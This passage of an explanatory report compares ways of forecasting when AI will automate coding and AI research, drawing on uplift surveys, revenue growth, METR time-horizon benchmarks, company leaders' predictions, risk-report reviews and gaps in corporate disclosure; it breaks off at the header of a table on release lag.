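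The two also disagreed about what reaching such a horizon would imply. Greenblatt's median estimate was that full automation of research engineering would come about two years after AI could complete month-long benchmark tasks.

### From coding uplift to May 2028

Lifland and colleagues added two measures, coding uplift and revenue, in August 2026, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would indicate an Automated Coder. Uplift has a clearer target. The team's formal model puts the uplift from an Automated Coder at 32 in the median case.

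They also published a simpler model with three inputs, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder. AI's contribution is therefore 1 today and has to reach 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

Counting from mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

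The target of 20 is below the formal model's 32 because that model leaves out the use of AI for coding tasks that people do more efficiently. A target of 32 would delay the date by only three or four months.

The doubling time comes mostly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting the baseline of 1, AI's contribution rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The later figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt believed the true figure was longer. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2027.

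Staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but exaggerating by a constant factor does not affect the growth rate. If they always report three times AI's true contribution, the true figures were 0.083 and 1, still a twelvefold increase. Exaggeration makes the doubling time wrong only if that factor has changed over time.

Present uplift has no such protection, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study published in February 2026 found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April survey found an average of 4, but Todd doubts this figure, partly because METR had found that engineers greatly overestimate their gains. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all AI research work, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The table varies present uplift and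 holds the other two inputs fixed.

| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings to reach 20 | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | Bottom of METR's range | 8.89 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The dates span more than two and a half years. The last two rows are probably too late, because they use results published in February as if they were from August. With a five-month doubling time, an uplift of 1.2 in February would have grown to about 1.46 by August, and the Automated Coder would arrive in November 2028. There would still be 14 months between the date from METR's upper figure and the date from Anthropic's survey.

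Outsiders cannot settle which figure is right, because only an AI company can measure it directly by comparing similar work done with and without its newest models. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement based on a small study, a company survey and a colleague's private guess. Anyone can check the simple arithmetic that follows, but the result depends heavily on this number, which the public cannot observe.

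In the team's full model, AI's contribution grows faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Hiring and the supply of computing power also affect the pace. After considering the full model and other evidence, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation produces with his inputs.

### Revenue as a measure

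Outsiders can track revenue more easily than uplift, and revenue has no maximum, unlike a test score. Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, since customers who pay more for AI are probably getting more use from it.

The growth rate depends heavily on the period chosen. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose, which could happen even if neither company's growth rate changed. Once Anthropic has most of the market, it can't gain much more from its rivals, and Todd thinks its growth may then slow to the industry's pace.

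Extrapolating from shorter periods can give absurd results. Wiblin reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, reached $47 billion in May 2026. Over the previous five and a half months, it had grown at a rate of 85-fold a year. If that continued, Anthropic's annualised revenue would match the world's current economic output by early 2028. Lifland and colleagues assume that growth will slow, and their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

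The forecasters' model links revenue to ECI rather than simply extending revenue through time, so a slowdown in building data centres, for example, would slow capabilities and then revenue. They then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. If the figure is $1 trillion a year, Anthropic would reach it in early 2028, starting from $47 billion in May 2026 and growing sixfold a year. If the figure is $5 trillion, the date moves to around the end of 2028. A company could have an Automated Coder without earning either amount, since it might keep its best system for its own research and sell something weaker.

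Revenue also rises for reasons unrelated to capability. Wiblin cites estimates that the gross margin on running Anthropic's models went from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, and that the rent for an older type of AI chip had risen by half since December. Both increases suggest that computing power is scarce and that sellers can charge more for it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their revenue function leaves out margins and the share of computing power that companies devote to serving customers, and they adjust the growth rate by feel to allow for these.

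### How one product release changes a forecast

Many forecasters have no formal model and revise their dates when a new product does better or worse than they expected. Greenblatt's post on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is unusually explicit about this kind of revision. At the start of that year, he had thought much larger reinforcement-learning runs might produce a jump in ability, which by August could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours and near-perfect scores on a standard programming benchmark.

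The expected jump did not happen. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a longer-run average of 210, but the data also fitted a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 model followed by a return to the old rate. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

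Greenblatt extrapolated the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, then added time for the remaining steps. If that length doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, or August 2029. He allowed roughly two more years for full automation of research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half after that for the rest of AI research. Together, these estimates put full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033. For it to happen before 2029, AI would have to reach month-long tasks by about the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. Greenblatt gave that a 25% chance, and he doubted that the remaining steps would fit into a year even then.

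Greenblatt also counted part of this evidence in favour of earlier dates, because a fast trend that had held for another year was a better basis for extrapolating to 2033. He judged that this did not outweigh the missing jump, but another forecaster could accept every number in the post and conclude that it did. A reader who had expected AI progress to stall in 2025 should have moved towards earlier dates after seeing the same evidence.

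Greenblatt expected models to reach a 50% horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028, which at his growth rate implies one week in mid-2027. According to Faisal, recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a week by November 2026, earlier than Greenblatt expected. The horizon is only the first part of his forecast. He also allowed about two years between models completing long benchmark tasks and automating engineering, an estimate that has not yet been tested.

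### Tests that run out before the milestone

The main objection to these methods is that the best measurements use tasks much shorter than the forecasts' targets. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original time-horizon test took people eight hours or less. Even after the January revision, the longest took about 30 hours. Kokotajlo's forecasts used Automated Coder targets of one year and three years.

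A test becomes less precise as models approach its limit. When a model completes nearly everything, its estimated horizon depends on a few failures among the longest tasks, where METR has most often had to guess how long a human would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. By early March she already considered this much too conservative, but the test was no longer precise enough to measure by how much.

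*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. METR's benchmark shows a trend over several years, but it is too noisy to show whether progress sped up last quarter, which is what forecasters most want to know when a new model comes out.

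On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgement. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Models did less well on the judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

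These results matter for the choice of target because designing a good test is part of AI research. A model could have a very long horizon on checkable coding tasks and still be unable to replace researchers. Wiblin notes that the people METR times are new to the code, and that an employee who knows it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. A model's horizon could be ten times shorter when measured against such employees, a difference of about 13 months if horizons double every four months.

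Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an even wider gap. OpenAI and Google have released figures on how well AI completes real work inside their companies. For the same models, the 80% horizons that Naam infers from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the pace of one doubling every four months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. It converts ECI scores into horizons instead of measuring them directly, real work may include tasks that nobody could complete, and Anthropic, which did not publish comparable data, may be ahead of both companies.

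Forecasters who rely on trends can reply that they no longer depend on one test. Uplift and revenue have no fixed maximum, unlike scores on a set of tasks, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from time horizon, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident. Lifland and colleagues call the agreement a "somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecast is robust.

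The three methods are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. All three feed into the same model and share its assumptions about computing power and the pace of research. One person also chose the uncertain inputs for each, including the horizon and revenue that would correspond to an Automated Coder. Someone who already expects an Automated Coder around 2028 may find the values that lead to that date more plausible. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but accept that they may have been biased without knowing it. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs.

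The three authors also reached quite different dates with the same three methods. The table gives their all-things-considered forecasts.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

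Their medians are more than two years apart, and their 90% dates are about forty years apart. Halstead thought his own model's output was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Less than three months later, new evidence from inside Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to forecast that a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027.

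## How much do statements from AI companies tell an outsider?

Only AI companies can measure uplift properly, so outsiders have to guess at it, but the companies do publish a good deal about themselves. Some of their statements predict when AGI will arrive, and others report what is already happening inside the company, such as how much of its code AI writes. Nobody can check a prediction until its date comes. Reports of present work describe what the company has already observed, so the main doubts are how well it measured this and which results it left out.

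### The dates that company leaders give

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in introducing their scenario. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours summarised company leaders' views as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and noted that the definition was unclear.

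Amodei had already given the fullest definition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he described "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does and work alone on a task for weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition is at least as demanding as TED-AI and far more demanding than an Automated Coder. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or "considerably further out". He saw a strong chance that it would come very soon but gave no probability.

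Altman's statements are harder to test. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected 2026 to bring systems that can work out new insights, and thought 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world. He published a plan with a firmer date in 2026 with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese news report on the plan, OpenAI believes that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its researchers. A company could reach that goal and still be far from a Superhuman AI Researcher.

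Altman also talks about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July, ABC News reported his claim that it had already arrived (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Sanders points out that the term has no agreed threshold, which may explain why Altman could say in July that the singularity had arrived and in December that it was still to come.

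Elon Musk, whose companies also build AI, has given the earliest dates. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September he predicted that AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, thinks Musk has simply pushed the date back by two years. Marcus says he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). The milestones differ a little, since an AI could be smarter than any one person without being superhuman at every digital task, but Musk gave the new date without mentioning the old one.

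None of these leaders gave a numerical probability for the dates above, so an outsider can't tell whether "could" means 10% or 60%. Nor can an outsider score the forecasts later or average them with others.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic went further than its chief executive's essays in March 2025, when it told the White House's science and technology office in an official document that it expected powerful AI to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Greenblatt examined this prediction later that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* As far as he knew, no other AI company had an official timeline.

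The prediction needed some work before anyone could test it. "Expect" suggests a probability above 50%, but on other occasions the company and Amodei used weaker words such as "could". Greenblatt assumed they meant about 50%. He then inferred from Amodei's description what a powerful AI would be able to automate:

- all or nearly all AI research and development, without human help
- the remote part of scientific research at any one company, in most relevant fields
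- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027. He thought the first would be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

July 2027 is late to find out whether the prediction was right, because anyone who believed it would want to prepare well before then. Greenblatt therefore worked out what should happen before that date if the prediction was on track. He compressed the timeline of the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length and assumed fairly smooth progress with no sudden breakthrough.

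| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Completes most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
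| February 2027 | | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI finishes training |

He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was METR's time-horizon trend, which pointed to a 50% horizon of only 16 hours at the end of 2026. He also considered several ways progress might beat the trend. AI might speed up its own development, but he thought engineers could become much faster before overall progress did. The horizon might start to grow superexponentially, but the change would have to take almost full effect within the next two doublings. A breakthrough might also break the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large come about once a decade.

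Progress since then has been faster than Greenblatt's trend and slower than the compressed scenario. To compare them, he halves METR's 50% horizon, because he expects real engineering inside a company to be harder for AI than METR's tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how AI is speeding up the company's own research, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. Half of that is one working day, so in spring 2026 the scenario's March step looked roughly on time. Faisal put the best models in November at about a week, or 40 working hours, which halves to 20, but the June step needed 80. Two more doublings at the recent pace of 3.6 months each would take about seven months, so public models would reach the June 2026 step around June 2027, a year late.

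Unreleased models may be further along, but Anthropic does not claim to have powerful AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors, "We are not there yet." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so he evidently thought it had not happened yet. By Greenblatt's rule, the prediction has seven months left. If it fails, that alone will be only weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement, since half of well-calibrated 50% forecasts fail. Greenblatt accepts this but wants the people who made the prediction to admit the miss and adjust.

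On one measure, though, Anthropic seemed to be well ahead of the scenario, which has engineers working 1.8 times as fast in March 2026. That month, the company's researchers estimated their own uplift at 4 times. A comment shared by the forum user wunan had already made the same point about an earlier Anthropic survey, which found a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3 among heavy users. If accurate, these figures would mean that even the most aggressive public scenarios had underestimated progress, but the commenter suspected that staff were exaggerating.

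### How far to trust the staff surveys

The figure of 4 comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

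Other results in Anthropic's account concern research judgement, which matters more for full automation. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what to do next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The improvement is informative, but the 64% does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had gone wrong and used another Claude model as the judge.

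In a separate safety project, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of it in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Because Anthropic discloses these limits, its account is more useful to a reader than a company leader's predicted date for AGI, though Anthropic also decides which projects to make public.

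Unlike a staff poll, METR's uplift trial had a comparison group. METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly decided, for each of more than 800 tasks, whether they could use AI. Among ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among 47 newcomers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Some forecasters start from these results, which correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but both intervals include no effect.

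METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Other people refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore had too few of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some participants also ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken.

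The trial's uplift figure of 1.2 and the poll's figure of 4 are not directly comparable, because the trial tested open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, while the poll asked employees of an AI company about a newer model.

Wording probably explains some of the gap too. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median worker thought AI made tasks three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value were only between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in far less time than it once took, for example, but this adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff surveys measured something closer to speed. The March poll asked about work people would have done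 anyway, to avoid this problem, but respondents may not have followed the instruction.

People also misjudge their own gains. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI slowed developers down, and they overestimated the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the 2026 survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two, and was confident that both were overstating the gain.

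Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought it almost impossible and someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer.

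Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to help decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. It followed up with the five people whose first answers implied more risk. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it had only summaries of them.

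In May 2026 METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported this and nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research during months of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but did not.

The two surveys give Anthropic opposite incentives. High uplift makes its products look valuable, but high capability in a risk report means the company has to make a longer and more difficult safety case. An outsider therefore can't correct the company's figures by adjusting them all downwards.

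### How much research does eight times the code produce?

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate uplift from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code rather than from staff impressions, working out how much extra research the increase implied (Kwa, 2026). He stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own, and that some colleagues disagree.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments. A standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, then gives

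research output = √(code × other work).

In this model, if the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays constant, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. AI then helps as much as if every researcher did everything 2.8 times as fast.

The result depends little on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding once AI makes it quick. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding at least 23 times faster, which would free a great deal of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time coding, so part of the eightfold rise comes from the extra hours and the speed-up per hour is smaller. The two effects nearly cancel, and uplift stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions.

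Kwa's weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. People also now ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, suggests that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that about half the code might have very little value.

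The table applies Kwa's simple formula to these allowances. Its last column uses a rough rule he takes from Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI progress rises with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 when computing power is fixed.

| Allowance for longer or less useful code | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift | Speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.83 times as many lines (Kwa's central figure) | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
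| 1.5 times as many lines, half of little value (Rush) | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, but notes that it could be higher because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. In April 2026 Anthropic had said that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. All three rows are compatible with that statement, though the first only loosely.

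These figures also affect whether the early-2027 prediction looked on track in mid-2026. Greenblatt's scenario needed a speed-up of 1.8 times in March and almost 3 times in June. The staff poll put Anthropic well ahead of that schedule, Kwa's estimate puts it roughly on time, and Rush's allowances put it behind. An outsider's view of the prediction therefore depended heavily on how many of Anthropic's new lines of code were worth writing, which only Anthropic could find out.

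### Motives for exaggeration and for candour

The most common reason for discounting company statements is that the companies have a financial motive for making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, a figure that is more plausible if AI will soon do most office work. According to 新智元, OpenAI published its plan for March 2028 on the same day it confidentially filed for its own share offering.

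Sincere leaders may be biased too. Like company researchers, they may have chosen their jobs because they already expected rapid progress, and they have since spent years on work that matters most if they are right. 80,000 Hours adds that company leaders have no particular expertise in forecasting. Amodei acknowledged part of the problem in 2024, when he said he had written little about AI's benefits because companies that do so can sound "like propagandists".

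However, AI company leaders know things that nobody else does. 80,000 Hours thinks they have the best view of the next generation of AI and, despite their optimism, have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that AGI will arrive later than they say, but perhaps by only a few years.

A public prediction can also damage some of its author's credibility if it proves wrong. Anthropic gave the US government a date in writing, which its critics can check, and Greenblatt gives the company some credit for that. The damage may be small, though. Musk's guess for 2025 was wrong, but his next one still reached more than a million people.

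Some recent statements seem to go against the speaker's interests. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He called for companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In December, Altman said that self-improving AI would need limits on how fast and how far it goes. Sanders reports that Altman found this hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist".

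These warnings may hurt the companies less than they appear to. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown, and a slowdown that binds every company would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei writes that companies could slow down together without losing their commercial advantage. Caution also helps with hiring, since he says many of Anthropic's recruits came because of its reputation for responsible practices. The promise to admit evaluators is harder to explain as marketing, because the evaluators could check what the company says.

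An outsider can weigh a company's statement by asking how likely the company would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is greatly speeding up a company's research, and the company then announces that it is. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement should raise the outsider's estimate to only 27%. If an evaluator's presence reduces the chance of a false announcement from 60% to 10%, the same announcement should raise the estimate to 69%.

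### Were outsiders wrong to be surprised?

In November 2026 METR reported from inside Anthropic that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, and many forecasters brought their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues they should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that AI was accelerating their research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz thinks people who changed their minds a great deal were right to do so, but that the size of the change showed an earlier mistake.

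This is a persuasive criticism of how outsiders treated reports about present work. Amodei's September essay and the Opus 5.5 estimate were both public, and METR's investigation supported both. Outsiders had some excuse, because the companies' earlier figures had been unreliable. Taken literally, the March poll implied an uplift that Anthropic itself considered too high. But the argument gives little support to the leaders' dates. A doubled rate of progress makes powerful AI by early 2027 more likely than Greenblatt's 6% implied, but public models in November were still about a year behind the schedule that the prediction required.

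## What can outsiders not see, and how does that distort their estimates?

AI companies use new models internally before they sell them and publish only part of what they learn, so Anthropic's unreleased models may have been closer than public ones to the schedule its prediction required. To extrapolate a trend, an outsider needs a present level, a growth rate, a target and some reason to think the growth will last, and any of these can be wrong because of information the outsider can't see.

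### What companies keep to themselves

| What outsiders cannot see | Step of the forecast it affects | Likely error in the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Present level of capability, and the growth rate if companies change how long they hold models back | Usually too late |
| Training compute (the computing power that goes into building a model) | Whether past growth can continue | Either way |
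| New training methods | Future growth rate | Either way |
| Use of AI inside the company | Present uplift, and how much AI speeds up its own development | Either way |
| Failed training runs | Cost and difficulty of each advance | Usually too early |
| Unpublished test results | Present level, and distance to the target | Either way |

A forecaster who extrapolates from public models starts from too low a level if a company has a better one it hasn't released. Wiblin recounts that in May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture about the unit distance problem. Outsiders could not tell from one proof how far ahead of public models it was.

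When a company's models improve greatly in a year, outsiders cannot tell from public test scores whether the cause was more computing power or a better training method, which makes it harder to predict whether the growth will continue. If the company used ten times as much computing power, growth will slow once it can no longer buy chips that fast. If it found a better method, the gains may end when that method cannot be improved further, or more such methods may follow.

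The public doesn't see failed runs, so progress looks cheaper than it is. This is hard to correct for, because few companies publish their costs, and the final run's share can vary widely among those that do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what AI companies disclose, reports that IBM spent about $10 million on a small model, but only $2 million of it on the final run of pre-training, the main stage of training. The rest went on data, trial runs to choose settings, and later training and experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent $7 million to $8 million, about 80% of it on the final run, by the index's reading. An outsider who estimated the cost of OpenAI's final run would therefore still not know whether it was a fifth of the total or most of it.

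Present uplift depends on how companies use AI internally, and different estimates of uplift moved the date of the Automated Coder by more than a year in Kokotajlo's simple model. Sarma and colleagues want companies to monitor this themselves and share the results, because outsiders' inferences from indirect signals would be "far less reliable". They expect companies to hesitate, since a company that is the only one to publish such figures may help its competitors or draw regulators' attention.

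Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a published summary can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

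The public sentence was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only "not yet" would probably not have guessed this.

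### How much companies disclose

The transparency index scores companies on 100 questions about what they make public, from training data to rules for users. The average score of the 13 companies it covered in 2025 was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine questions about computing power, and Google scored on one. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for the final training run and for research and development. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

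The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, because the researchers also changed the test. They kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made several others stricter. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the training compute of its main model in 2024 but gave no figure for its 2025 model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta issued no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about them.

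Companies publish far more about what their models can do, though often in a form that outsiders can't check. Twelve of the 13 gave results from capability tests, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model was trained on some of the answers, its score overstates its ability, and a forecaster who uses the score will overestimate current capabilities. Unreleased models cause the opposite error, leading forecasters to underestimate them.

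The index assessed models current in May 2025, before Anthropic began publishing surveys and other figures on its own use of AI. Disclosure has therefore improved on at least one subject that matters to forecasters, though companies still withhold a good deal. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with some results of internal monitoring for signs of faster AI research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

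### How a release lag distorts a trend

The release lag is the time between a model existing inside a company and its becoming public. The following figures are invented to show what it does to a forecast. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles its time horizon every four months, and that the company always releases a model six months after building it. Public models are then one and a half doublings behind, and outsiders understate the company's present capability by a factor of

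2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

The capability of public models still doubles every four months, so outsiders measure the growth rate correctly and get only the level wrong. They also correctly forecast when a milestone will reach the public. Their estimate of when it first exists inside the company will be six months late, but anyone who knows the lag can subtract it.

A changing lag distorts outsiders' estimates more than a constant one. Suppose the lag grows from two months to six over a year, while the company's internal models double every four months. On 1 January the public sees what the company had at the start of November, and on the next 1 January it sees what the company had at the start of July. The public has seen only eight months of progress in a year, so public models have doubled twice and internal ones three times. Outsiders therefore measure a doubling time of six months and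 conclude that AI is progressing more slowly than it is.

If the lag shrinks, they make the opposite mistake. The table shows the effect on a forecast of a milestone that internal models will reach in 24 months, after six more doublings.

| Release lag over the past year | Doubling time outsiders measure | Doublings they think remain | Their forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
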